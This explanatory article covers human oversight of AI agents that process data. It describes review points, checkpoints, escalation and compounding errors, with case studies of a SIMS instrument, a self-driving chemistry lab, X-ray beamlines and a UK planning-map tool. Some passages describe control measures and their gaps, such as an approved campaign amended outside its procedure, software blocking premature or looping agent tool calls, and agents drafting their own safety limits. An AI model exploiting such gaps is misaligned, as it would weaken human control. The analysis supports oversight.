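# Human review of AI data processing: where people check the results and how much checking is needed

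## Where a person can check an automated data workflow

AI systems now do much of the work of processing raw data such as survey answers, instrument readings and satellite images. They correct, sort and count the data and write up the result. Many of these systems are agents, which carry out a task in several steps and choose tools, such as program code or a laboratory instrument, as they go. In most designs, a person sets the objective and looks at the result, and the agent does the processing in between. The person's part is usually called human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term for any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. How much oversight a piece of data work gets depends first on where in the process a person can check it.

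### One workflow and its review points

Suppose a city's roads department has 1,200 reports from residents about damaged streets and wants to know which districts to repair first. An agent reads the raw records into a table. It cleans them by merging duplicates, correcting dates and dropping reports without a usable address, which leaves 1,000. It labels each remaining report with a cause, such as a pothole or flooding. It then analyses the labels by counting the causes in each district, and writes a report that ranks the districts.

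A review point is a place in a workflow where a person looks at something and can change or stop it. This workflow can have up to five review points.

1. Setting the objective: an officer writes down what the department wants to know and which reports count.
2. Approving the plan: the officer reads the steps the agent proposes, including its rule for dropping incomplete reports, before it touches any record.
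3. Checking during the run: the agent pauses after cleaning, say, and the officer looks through the 200 records that have gone.
4. Checking the outputs: the officer compares labels with what residents wrote, for all 1,000 reports or for a sample.
5. Reading the final result: the officer reads the ranking and the text around it.

The first of these is strictly a place to make decisions, but it is included because people make mistakes there too. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test around one such mistake in *From Review to Reuse*. A written instruction mixed up "former" and "latter", so the agent, following it exactly, posted the irrelevant news articles to a team's chat channel and filed the relevant ones in a spreadsheet.

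Real designs combine several review points. *Plumbline* (2026), for example, is a system for checking whether language models have been trained correctly. A human reviewer sets the task, approves the agent's plan and decides on every critical change, such as a rerun outside the plan or a fix that alters what a check validates. A second agent then rebuilds each finding from the raw records, and the reviewer confirms it. Each version of the system also has pass and fail rules fixed in advance, so the agent chooses which checks to run but not how to judge the results.

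Checking during the run takes the most planning, because somebody has to decide when to pause. A checkpoint is a planned pause at which a person, or the system itself, judges the work before it continues. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) proposes one after each stage of an AI-assisted study: the literature search, the experiment code, the results and the draft. A statistical claim should be verified more carefully than a formatting change, which needs only a glance. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology authority, wants human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Other designs call for a check when a trigger occurs. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* lists uncertainty thresholds, risk levels and sensitive contexts as reasons to hand a case to a person, a step known as escalation.

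All this checking takes time. Reviewers become a bottleneck when volumes are high, as the Alan Turing Institute notes, and their attention declines. If they wait until the end to check, errors accumulate and take more work to fix. As a partial remedy for errors found late, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) suggests letting the user return to the faulty step, change it and continue from there without rerunning the whole workflow.

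### Unsupervised steps

A step is unsupervised if its output is used without anyone having seen it, or a sample of it, in a form that would let them notice an error.

In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed seven data scientists who regularly use AI tools. Three did not inspect each intermediate step and relied on the tool unless an output seemed wrong. Lack of interest does not fully explain this, since one participant could not tell from the stream of code whether the system was cleaning data or training a model, and four wanted to interrupt, redirect or verify the work while it was still running.

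A person may also check the work, perhaps carefully, but look at something that doesn't show the error. In one task, Wu and colleagues asked participants to review the work of an agent that was supposed to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. The agent read the existing reviews but didn't use them as a filter, so it added everything. The final output gave little sign of this, and none of the five people who had only the chat view and the output caught it. Six others could also open a diagram of the agent's steps, where the link between reading the old reviews and filtering the new ones was missing, and two of them noticed the problem.

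The roads department could have the same problem. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, point out that dropping incomplete records can change the population an analysis represents. If residents of one district tend to leave out the house number, that district loses reports at the cleaning step and drops in the ranking. The officer who reads the finished report sees only a tidy table with plausible numbers. Dropping the records may have been reasonable, but the officer had no chance to make that decision.

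Automatic tests can also miss this kind of error. Sun and colleagues deliberately made five changes to the documented behaviour of each software project, keeping only changes that left the existing tests passing. In one example, they replaced an exact-match scoring rule with a looser one based on similar meaning. The program still ran and passed its tests, but the score now measured something else.

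A fuller record helps only if the reviewer sees it. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026), discussing satellite mapping, says that "a human can only check what is shown." Agents usually leave a trace log of their steps, code, tool calls and intermediate results. According to *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analyses, these logs reveal invalid computations that an agent might leave out of its final report.

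A step no longer counts as unsupervised once a person looks at a sample of its output, but the sample may miss the errors. If 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a random sample of 50 has roughly a 65% chance of including at least one wrong label.

The term is unrelated to unsupervised learning, a family of machine-learning methods that find patterns in data without labels from people. A program could sort the residents' reports into groups by unsupervised learning, and the step would still be supervised in the sense used here if an officer then read every group. A step that used a classifier trained on thousands of human labels, which is supervised learning, would be unsupervised if nobody in the department looked at the output.

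### How errors add up

Suppose each of the five steps in the roads workflow (reading in, cleaning, labelling, analysing, reporting) comes out right 95% of the time, and that an error in one step has no bearing on errors in the others. The chance that all five are right is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

If each step in a five-step workflow is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, about 77% of runs are free of errors, and nearly one in four contains at least one. With ten steps, the share of error-free runs falls to about 60%, and with twenty to about 36%. If a person catches and repairs every error in one of the five steps, the share rises from 77% to 81%.

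Early steps matter more than later ones because the later ones use their output, but the multiplication treats all steps alike. A report lost during cleaning is never labelled or counted. An officer who finds the mistake at the end has to redo most of the work.

Treating errors as independent is also a simplification, because several errors often share a cause. If the only thing that ever goes wrong is a misread objective, which spoils all five steps at once, then 95% of runs are flawless and the rest are wrong at every step. The wrong runs may also be internally consistent, which makes them hard to spot. Still, some evidence supports the general worry. In one satellite-analysis benchmark, Angelidis and colleagues found that the gap between agents and an expert sequence of steps widened overall as the tasks grew longer.

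### Two scales of automation

"Automated" can describe anything from a spell-checker to a system that acts without its user's input. Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels of automation for the remote operation of undersea equipment, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added a second dimension, the type of function being automated. It separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. A system can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

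*Automation*, a textbook chapter by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), sets out the ten levels of automation for the deciding function. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 4 the computer suggests a single action, at level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a set time to veto the action. From level 7 it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

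In the roads example, a web form acquires the reports and the agent analyses them, both with little human work. The ranking is a suggestion, about level 4, and a manager sends out the repair crews. People formally keep the decision, but part of it is made in the step classed as analysis. Hornbæk and colleagues observe that deciding, unlike analysing, always involves assumptions about costs and values, and the rule for incomplete reports is based on one such assumption, that a report without an address is worth nothing.

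Parasuraman and colleagues recommend choosing the degree of automation first by its effect on human performance, and second by how reliable the machine is and how serious its consequences are. They put human performance first because automation changes what people do and can impose new demands on them, rather than simply replacing their work.

The other scale describes the person's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to act without its user. By this definition, even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper illustrates five roles using the same agent, tools and request, in which the user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

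| Role | What the user does | The user's part in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on demand | Finds the reports and datasets and writes the code, while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines |
| Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent, and can take over at any time | Edits the plan, keeps the data analysis and hands over the reading and summarising |
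| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Asks for changes to the plan, comments on findings and can pause the agent |
| Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent | Supplies a login and confirms the report's format; the agent has chosen the datasets |
| Observer | Watches the activity log and can only switch the agent off | Receives a finished report with code and figures |

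Further down the table, a person has fewer points at which to review the work. A consultant can still send the plan back, an approver sees the plan for information only, and an observer can change nothing except by stopping the run. Feng and colleagues think the risks of the observer role may outweigh its benefits in most cases, partly because simple errors can compound over many steps. They make an exception for material so complex that users' interventions would make the result worse.

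Others quickly adopted the five roles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses them to sort organisations' own agents by risk, and Angelidis and colleagues have adapted them to emergency mapping. A role does not determine how well a person performs it. Mitchell and colleagues complain that formal accounts of the user's changing role leave out the mental effort each change brings. An approver has to judge each decision as an expert in the task while keeping track of the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done.

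### Measuring the errors

To count errors, evaluators must compare the system's output with reference data, which are results that people have produced or confirmed for this purpose. Suppose officers have read all 1,000 street reports and found that 100 concern flooding. The agent labelled 80 reports as flooding, and 60 of those labels are right.

Precision is the share of the system's findings that are right: 60 of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of the true items that it found: 60 of 100, or 60%. F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower figure when they are far apart:

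F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67.

Simple accuracy would look far better, at 94%. The agent wrongly marked 20 of the 1,000 reports as flooding and missed 40 flood reports, or two in every five, but it classified the other 940 correctly. The effect of a review also depends on which reports a person checks. An officer who checks only the 80 reports marked as flooding can remove the 20 wrong ones and raise precision to 100%, but recall stays at 60% because the officer doesn't see the 40 missed reports.

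Precision and recall can also be used to score people's answers. When Wu and colleagues asked participants to list an agent's main steps from the chat view, precision averaged 0.95 and recall 0.78. Participants rarely invented a step, but they left out about a fifth of the main steps.

Reference data can be biased if the people who make them have already seen the machine's answer. A first answer, such as an AI draft, can pull a reviewer's judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports this kind of influence among crowdworkers who labelled deliberately ambiguous material while seeing AI suggestions, but leaves open whether specialists would resist it better. In a blind evaluation, the people who produce the reference data have not seen the system's output, which guards against anchoring.

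Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. In an experiment cited in the review, even very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly when a simulated AI suggestion was wrong, down from 82.3%.

The eight cases below differ in what people set at the start, what they review, what they don't see, and what anyone has measured about the errors that get through.

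## A laboratory instrument run by an agent on an approved plan

Secondary ion mass spectrometry (SIMS) measures what a solid is made of. A beam of ions erodes the surface, a process called sputtering, and the instrument sorts the charged fragments by mass. As the beam digs deeper, the readings form a depth profile, a record of how the composition changes below the surface. SIMS can detect some substances at parts per billion, but it destroys every spot it measures.

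The operator therefore can't repeat a bad measurement at the same spot. If the beam digs too fast, it goes through a thin film in too few readings to show a buried layer, and by the time anyone notices, the film at that spot is gone. The operator can move to a fresh spot, but the sample has a limited number of them. Looking up the right settings beforehand doesn't work either, because they depend mainly on how fast the sample erodes, which differs even between samples that should be alike.

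A trained researcher usually stays with the instrument, looks at each result and adjusts the settings, sometimes for days. Manufacturers also sell software that runs a queue of measurements overnight or over a weekend. It doesn't analyze the data between measurements, so one wrong setting can use up the sample before anyone notices.

In *PACE-SIMS*, Ievlev, Hare and colleagues (2026) use an agent to monitor and adjust a laboratory instrument. Their system, PACE (Pause–Assess–Correct–Execute), connects Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose language model, to an unmodified commercial instrument at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The researcher still decides what to investigate, whereas agents in some other systems choose their own hypotheses.

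### Two reviews before anything runs

The researcher first describes, in ordinary language, the questions, the samples, how good the data must be and what to do when a measurement falls short. The agent turns this into a plan that names the substances to track, the instrument settings and the order of the measurements. The plan also reserves some positions on the samples for tuning the settings and others as spares, so that a failed measurement can be repeated on an untouched spot on the same film.

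At the first review, the researcher checks whether the planned measurements are the right ones to answer the questions, and revises the plan in conversation with the agent until it is acceptable. The agent then writes the plan as a program containing the safety limits, settings and sequence of steps. At the second review, the researcher reads this program, starting with the safety limits, to check whether it is safe to run on the instrument. The instrument does not move until the researcher starts the run by hand.

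It makes sense to check whether a plan is scientifically sound separately from whether it is safe to run, because a sound plan can still include an unsafe movement, and a safe program can measure the wrong thing.

In the study that tested the system, the review changed the plan substantially. Over twelve turns of conversation, the researcher and the agent corrected a height limit on the sample stage that would have blocked every measurement position. They regrouped the repeats so that a change of settings couldn't fall between two repeats on the same film. They also confirmed which sample was in which position, because a mix-up would not have shown in the data and no later checkpoint could have caught it.

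The record of the study doesn't quite match the design, though. The paper's supplement also describes two gates, but at the first, the agent only confirmed that the measurement positions were unused and that no earlier data had leaked in. The second was the review of the plan, and the agent generated the program afterwards. The supplement's account of the gates doesn't include reading the program, but this may well have happened, since the main text treats it as a required step.

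### Four permitted decisions

A state machine, a conventional program that moves through defined steps, then carries out the measurements. It stops at each checkpoint and waits for the agent's decision. The plan sets where the checkpoints fall, and in this study there was one after every measurement. An experiment on how atoms diffuse as a sample heats up would need a single checkpoint at the end of the series, because pausing between measurements would upset the timing.

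A separate service reduces the raw data from gigabytes per measurement to a few kilobytes, such as a spectrum or a depth profile. The agent works only on this reduced data, which it compares with the criteria in the plan. Some criteria are hard, and a measurement that fails one is invalid, with no discretion for the agent. Others are advisory, and the agent judges whether a deviation from them matters. It then has to choose one of four decisions.

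1. Accept: the next measurement goes ahead unchanged.
2. Correct a parameter: the agent rescales a setting by a fixed rule, marks the measurement invalid, repeats it on a spare spot and keeps the new setting from then on.
3. Retry once: if the settings look right but the data are bad, the agent assumes a passing glitch and repeats the measurement on a spare spot with nothing changed.
4. Escalate and hold: if the retry fails too, or the agent can't classify the problem, the run stops until a person responds.

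The correction rule is simple proportion:

new setting = current setting × measured value / target value.

The study required 50 to 60 readings across each film, with a target of 55. The agent could adjust the number of frames of erosion between readings, and fewer frames meant more readings. One film gave 48 readings at 11 frames. The rule for adjusting the setting gave 11 × 48 / 55 = 9.6 frames, so the agent set it to 10.

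The researcher also approves in advance how the agent responds to each kind of problem. A saturated detector goes straight to a person because the agent has no permitted setting that would fix it. A uniform drop in signal only gets a flag because the study relies on ratios between signals, which the drop doesn't change. Such rules are hard to write consistently, and two in the supplement conflict. Under one, the agent flags a profile that is still distorted after a retry and carries on. Under the other, any second failure goes to the operator.

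All commands take the same route to the instrument. The agent writes a requested change into a shared record, and the state machine applies it when it is safe to do so. The researcher can overrule a decision or add a measurement at any time, but does so by instructing the agent, and the same limits apply. As a result, a single trace log records everything. The limits don't depend on the agent behaving well, because the state machine enforces them, the hardware has its own interlocks, and the agent's tools allow only certain operations.

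The researcher approves the rules for 35 decisions once, which avoids the fatigue of approving each decision separately. However, most individual measurements go forward without a person looking at them.

### The blind test

Ievlev and colleagues tested the system on four films of tungsten oxide, each about 45 nanometres thick and made with a different amount of oxygen. Each film had a buried layer enriched in oxygen-18, a heavier form of oxygen. The agent had to find the depth, thickness and enrichment of that layer, rank the films by enrichment, and work out whether the instrument's negative-ion or positive-ion mode distinguished the films better.

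The researchers mounted the films in random order and didn't tell the agent which was which. They also withheld an earlier calibration, in which an operator had used an atomic force microscope to measure how fast each film erodes. The agent ran in a fresh session, without access to earlier data on the same films. The agent's output can't have influenced the reference data either, since the calibration and the films' identities predated the run.

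The run took 8.1 hours and produced 35 measurements: 24 planned ones, six for tuning and reference, and five repeats. The plan assumed, as a human operator typically would, that one erosion setting would suit all four films. It suited only the film used for tuning. The others gave 48, 66 and 45 readings, all outside the required range, and the agent corrected each by the rule. A queue run entirely at the original setting would have spoiled the comparison for three of the four films.

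The other two repeats followed an unplanned fault. During work on the first film, the ion gun that supplies the analysis beam lost emission. The agent discarded the measurement and tried again on a spare spot, where the signal was about 30% too low. It attributed the problem to the beam rather than the sample, concluded that the fault would not clear by itself, and paused the run. An operator realigned the source, the third attempt passed, and the run resumed 13 minutes after the failed repeat ended.

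Before the run, the researchers stated four predictions and how close the results had to come to them. When they opened the sealed data, all four predictions held.

| Prediction | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The erosion rates inferred by the agent match the sealed calibration | Within 3% | 1.05% spread |
| The same beam dose removes the same mass from every film | Within 5% | 3.1% spread |
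| Settings found in the first mode need no correction in the second | No corrections | None |
| A final measurement reproduces the morning's oxygen-18 fraction | Within the run's own tolerance | 2.5% difference |

The agent also ranked the four films correctly by enrichment. This was not a hard test once the data were good, because enrichment ranged from 11.4% to 45.7% and repeats barely differed, although a random guess would be right only once in 24 attempts. The agent also worked out erosion rates from its own readings during the run, and their close match with the sealed rates is better evidence because it suggests that the agent's corrections followed a real property of the films. The predictions were fairly safe, since the operator who stated them had made the calibration and knew the order of the films, and the calibration data already showed the constant mass that the second prediction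 called for.

### What people still did, and what needed an agent

The researcher spent less than two hours on the work, according to the abstract. The breakdown adds up to slightly more, with 20 to 30 minutes of planning, about 40 minutes during the run and about an hour directing the analysis. Doing the measurements by hand would have taken a full working day at the instrument. These times don't include building the system. A laboratory copying it needs a programmer to write and validate the software that drives its own instrument, which Ievlev and colleagues found to be most of the work.

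The log shows more human input than the headline figure suggests. About an hour into the run, the researcher extended the quality checks to cover cross-sections of the film boundaries. Later the researcher pointed out that the checks missed a problem with the crater alignment. Less than an hour and a half before the end, another message gave the agent full autonomy. The paper reports that the last 6.7 hours passed without operator intervention "at the instrument", which does not rule out messages like these.

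The log and the main text also differ on who proposed one of the better ideas. In the second half of the run, the instrument went through the films in reverse order so that a slow drift during the day couldn't produce the same ranking twice. The main text credits the agent with proposing this during planning, but the log lists it as a human message during the run.

A checkpoint can only apply criteria that somebody has written, and in this run a person was still improving the criteria after the measurements had begun.

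Ievlev and colleagues, who developed the system, acknowledge that most of the job did not need an agent. Twenty-one measurements met every criterion and went forward unchanged, and the three corrections followed a formula. An ordinary control program with the same criteria would have done the same, and the developers later wrote one that reproduces the run's decisions from the logged data. They base their case for the agent on the ion gun. They argue that a program is easy to write once the events of a run are known, but that anticipating every possible fault beforehand would take more effort than the study warrants.

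That is plausible, but the only evidence is a single fault, and even there it is hard to tell how much the agent contributed. The plan already sent second failures to the operator, so a simple counter would have stopped the run at the same point if it had counted the weak repeat as a failure. If it had classed the repeat as a uniform drop in signal, it would have raised a flag and continued. The agent's diagnosis was useful because the rules allowed either response.

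The checkpoints also did not cover interpretation. An analysis made while the study was still blind concluded that the two modes gave oxygen-18 fractions that differed by a varying amount, so no single correction factor would work. A later analysis traced the variation to a slightly misplaced depth window and found a constant offset of about 5.3%. Every measurement behind the mistaken conclusion could have passed its checkpoint. The mistake could be corrected because the system keeps all the raw data, even though the spots themselves are gone.

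A harder problem is that the agent drafts the safety limits, which the researcher then approves and the state machine enforces. Enforcement is strong, but approval is weaker because the reviewer starts from the agent's draft and may check the limits on the page without asking which ones are missing. The faulty stage limit was too strict, so it would have been obvious as soon as the run began, whereas a limit that is too loose can go unnoticed until a command does damage. The researcher's instructions in this study included safety limits, so the agent had less to invent. The study didn't test whether a reviewer would notice a bad limit, for instance by planting one.

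It was also a single run, on one instrument and one kind of material. The people who evaluated the system had developed it and filed invention disclosures on it. They acknowledge that an agent's judgement, unlike fixed logic, may vary from run to run, but one run isn't enough to measure how much.

### An approved campaign and its amendments

A design from the University of Toronto relies on a similar kind of advance approval. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for self-driving laboratories, where software uses the results of one experiment to choose the next. The agent searched for the conditions that yield the most of a dye by choosing which of 28 small reaction mixtures, which people had prepared, to analyse next.

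The agent first drafts the limits of the campaign, including its objective, the instrument method, the number of injections and the permitted samples. An expert approves these limits and then switches on execution in a separate step. Within the limits, the agent needs no further approval. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted nearly eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

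Software checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had switched execution on, and three were identical repeated calls that could have turned into a runaway loop. The checks control whether a request may reach the instrument, but they can't detect whether a proposed reaction is dangerous. Liu and colleagues had three organic chemists review the agent's identification of the product. The chemists found it consistent with the evidence, and a separately synthesised sample of the dye confirmed it.

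About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every mixture to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record. The change was sensible, but it bypassed the procedure meant to control such changes. The PACE-SIMS design handles this better, since the researcher's changes during a run take the same route as the agent's. Nobody used the emergency stop in the Toronto campaign, so its reliability under real conditions is unknown.

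An expert who approves a generous injection limit, thinking it harmless, may also be changing how the agent searches. Liu and colleagues replayed the stored measurements under different limits. With tight limits, the agent typically reached the best mixture around its seventh injection. When it had enough injections to test all 28 mixtures, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one on the 21st. They ran only one replay at that limit, so the pattern may not hold.

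### Software for the operations, people for the interpretation

In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) treat an agent as a fallible operator that should never be the safety controller. Writing from the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago, they want limits on movement, speed and exposure built into the hardware or the control software, because a model may misread an instruction. They also want a person to confirm irreversible actions. Every SIMS measurement is irreversible, so PACE-SIMS would meet that standard only if approving the plan counts as confirming all the measurements in it.

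They also show how easily a device can be changed outside a single command path. One of the facility's tool servers refuses an agent's command to change a device while a scan is running, because both need the same slot in the control software. But it can't detect when a second program sends a command or an operator moves a motor by hand.

The same paper describes Dr. XAS, a data analysis assistant for X-ray absorption spectroscopy, which examines the surroundings of atoms by measuring how a material absorbs X-rays. Established software does the calculations, and the language model plans and explains them. Du and colleagues recommend giving the agent more autonomy step by step. A user might first ask only for a plan, then approve particular operations, inspect the intermediate results, change a constraint and rerun the step it affects. The answer comes with the assumptions behind it, such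 as which part of the data the software fitted and which parameters it held fixed. A curve can fit well even when an assumption is poor, and an expert who sees only the final number cannot object to that assumption. The paper does not measure how well Dr. XAS performs or how many errors experts catch this way, so the argument for this approach rests on principle for now.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what people catch. At Brookhaven National Laboratory, one scientist directed a team of agents through three sessions of X-ray measurements, totalling more than 50 active hours. A lead agent passed work to others that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next position and drew the plots. The researchers kept every message and used AI models, with human checks on samples, to trace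 who introduced, noticed and fixed each corrected error.

Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved at least two participants. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text, yet caught someone else's error in 18% of the corrections in two sessions and 8% in the other. The scientist caught many of these errors by looking at plots. The scientist noticed that the software had fitted orientations where there was no valid peak, and that the measurements were drifting towards the wrong crystal structure. Agents tended to find problems through code and logs. They also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten.

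From this, Luthra and colleagues conclude that deterministic checks, which always give the same answer for the same input, can often verify operations, while scientific interpretation often needs human judgement. In one of their own examples, however, it was the scientist who caught an operational problem. The team had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist saw on the map that the points still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres, so the setting was correct but had no effect.

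A person found that operational fault by eye, but a few lines of code that nobody had thought to write could have compared the actual spacing with the setting. The gaps that the researcher found in the PACE-SIMS quality checks were of the same kind. Expert attention may therefore be most useful early in a run, when it can reveal missing checks that software can then apply to every later measurement. The number of errors that everyone at Brookhaven missed is unknown, because the audit could trace only errors that somebody had corrected.

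## Planning records digitised with every record reviewed

Extract, a UK government tool, turns scanned planning documents into map data, and an officer reviews every record before using it. Nobody approves a processing plan beforehand, because the steps are always the same. In the laboratory cases, by contrast, an expert approved the rules in advance, and most measurements then went ahead without review.

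The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a team inside the UK government, built Extract with the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG). Every local planning authority in England, usually the local council, has had free access since June 2026. Extract handles three types of document:

- Conservation area documents mark out places whose architectural or historic character the council wants to protect.
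- Article 4 directions withdraw certain development rights, so that owners need planning permission for changes they could otherwise make without it.
- Tree preservation orders forbid people to fell or cut particular trees without the council's consent.

Anyone planning an extension needs to know whether one of these covers the site, and the answer is often in a scanned file or on a paper map. *Extract evaluation*, i.AI's own study of the tool, estimates that England has 190,000 to 240,000 such documents, about nine in ten of them tree preservation orders. Only 20% to 25% are on the Planning Data Platform, the national website for this data. Digitising a document by hand takes 15 minutes to two hours.

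### From a scanned map to coordinates

Extract follows the same steps as a mapping officer. It uses Google's Gemini models to read the text and Meta's Segment Anything, an image-analysis model, to help with the maps, according to Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud Summit*. The steps fail for different reasons.

1. Find the map. Extract locates the map in the uploaded file and saves it as an image. This nearly always works, unless the file has no map or the map runs over several pages.
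2. Place it on a modern map. Extract finds the area from road names and other named landmarks, then lines up the roads and buildings with today's map. It can fail if the scan is faded, the area has changed a lot, or the map shows open countryside or a single property. In user testing, it couldn't place a map from Stoke-on-Trent that had no road names, no addresses and no council name.
3. Trace the shapes. Extract draws the boundary or marks each tree. Dotted lines, hatching and crowded maps cause trouble here. It failed to draw the boundary of the Regent's Canal conservation area in London from a map that also showed a second conservation area and several categories of building.
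4. Convert to coordinates. Extract projects the traced shapes onto the modern map. This step doesn't rely on AI, but it carries over any errors from the second and third steps.

The second and third steps don't depend on each other. If Extract traces a boundary correctly but puts it in the wrong street, the officer can keep the shape and move it.

A draft takes about two minutes to produce. The officer then checks it one element at a time, with the original document open in a pop-up window. They correct any errors and mark each element as complete. The officer can check the map's placement separately from the tracing, so an error in either should be visible. In user tests, the review took 5 to 20 minutes when the draft map was good.

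This review compares the draft with the document, which may itself be out of date. The evaluators found a few drafts containing trees or zones missing from the council's existing record. Extract had read the orders correctly, but someone had since felled the tree or removed the zone from the order. An officer who checked such a draft carefully against the original would find it correct.

### How good the drafts are

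i.AI ran Extract on 413 documents that councils had already digitised by hand, and compared the drafts with the existing records. Those records predate the drafts, so Extract can't have influenced them.

For conservation areas and Article 4 directions, a draft counted as good if it overlapped with the hand-drawn area by at least 80%. The measure of overlap is called intersection over union:

overlap = area inside both shapes / area inside at least one of them.

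Suppose a conservation area covers 90 equal plots of land, and the draft covers 80 of them plus 10 plots next door. The two shapes share 80 plots and together cover 100, so the overlap is exactly 80% and the draft passes. If someone published it unchanged, ten owners would wrongly appear to be free of the restrictions and ten others would wrongly appear to be bound by them. The evaluators acknowledge that a draft that passes can still be wrong, and they chose the threshold to pick out drafts that need only minor edits.

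The standard for tree preservation orders is looser. At least 80% of the trees and zones (such as groups of trees or woods) must be roughly in the right place, with trees within 10 metres of their true position and zones overlapping the correct area by at least 30%. An error of 10 metres can easily place a tree in a neighbour's garden. The evaluators justify the looser standard on the grounds that zones are usually small, simple shapes, which are hard to position but easy for an officer to correct.

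| Document type | Documents tested | Expected share of good draft maps | Good in all three runs | Good in some runs | Poor in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation area | 211 | 81–89% | 79% | 10% | 12% |
| Article 4 direction | 80 | 40–58% | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| Tree preservation order | 122 | 58–72% | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| All types | 413 | 59–72% | 64% | 14% | 22% |

Conservation areas did best because their documents tend to be newer, with maps that resemble modern ones. They also have the least work left, since 86% to 88% of them are already on the national platform. Perhaps three-quarters of the documents for Article 4 directions are still missing from the platform, and about half of the drafts for these directions can be expected to fall short.

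Overall, i.AI expects 59% to 72% of drafts to need only minor edits. It concludes that Extract "is not suitable to be an automated solution" and that users need to review and correct its drafts. That seems clearly right, because without review about a third of the new records would have poor maps and many of the rest would have small errors. Checking only a sample, as some teams do with consultation responses, would leave most of the poor maps uncorrected, and each one affects particular owners.

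Extract could perform worse on new documents than it did in the test. It is mainly for documents that nobody has digitised, whereas every document in the test already had a digital record. i.AI assumes that the two groups don't differ significantly, but if councils digitised their clearest maps first, the remaining ones will be harder to process.

The results also don't show how Extract compares with a person at drawing maps, although that was one of i.AI's questions. The evaluators treated a single hand-drawn record as the right answer, so any mistake in that record counted against Extract. Two officers working separately from the same faded map might also produce drawings that overlap by less than 80%.

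Dates in both versions could be checked against the source document, and the manual records were less accurate. The existing records had the correct date for when the council made a tree preservation order in 66% of cases, compared with 93% for Extract. Most of the difference arose because people had left the field blank in 27% of cases. For the date the council confirmed the order, the figures were 59% and 74%, and in nearly all the remaining cases the document had no date for Extract to find. When a document lacked a date, Extract usually left the field blank but occasionally used a different date from the page. On the national platform, 26% of records have no start date and 16% have no name.

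### The same document, three times

Extract can produce different drafts from the same scan. The evaluators ran the whole test set three times and got at least one good draft for 78% of the documents. An officer who runs the tool only once is likely to get a good draft for fewer documents, because some of that 78% also had one or two poor drafts.

The evaluation's text puts the share of documents that gave mixed results at around one in five, but its table puts it at 14%, possibly because conservation area documents, which gave the steadiest results, make up half of the test set but only about 6% of the documents in England. Weighting the three document types by their estimated national numbers gives about 18%.

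An officer who gets a poor draft could therefore run Extract again before redrawing the map by hand, and sometimes this would work. Software could also compare two drafts of the same document and warn the officer when they differ, which would help with the documents that gave mixed results. It might not help with the 22% that came out poor every time, because a map without road names is just as hard to place on the third attempt. Extract may repeat the same mistake, and the matching drafts would then make a wrong map look reliable.

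### What the review does to the time saved

Suppose a council has 100 records to digitise, each of which would take an officer an hour by hand. Extract produces a good draft for 67 of them, and the officer finishes each of these in 18 minutes, which is 70% less time. The officer saves no time on the other 33.

67 × 0.3 hours + 33 × 1 hour = 20.1 + 33 = 53.1 hours

The council saves about 47 of its 100 hours. i.AI did this calculation with a range of times and success rates, and estimated a saving of 40% to 55%. For a council with around 600 documents, it expects the work to take 260 hours, down from 515.

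Records with poor drafts take up 33 of the 53 hours in the example, so the council would gain more from a higher share of good drafts than from faster processing. If officers spent ten minutes longer reviewing each of the 67 good drafts, the total would rise to about 64 hours and the saving would fall to 36%.

i.AI had no data on how long it takes to repair a poor draft, so it assumed that this takes as long as starting from scratch. It considers the assumption pessimistic, since every draft in its tests was at least partly right. On the other hand, the officer first has to notice that a draft is poor, which also takes time. The evaluators say that their confidence in the estimates is low, because they watched only a small number of users under test conditions.

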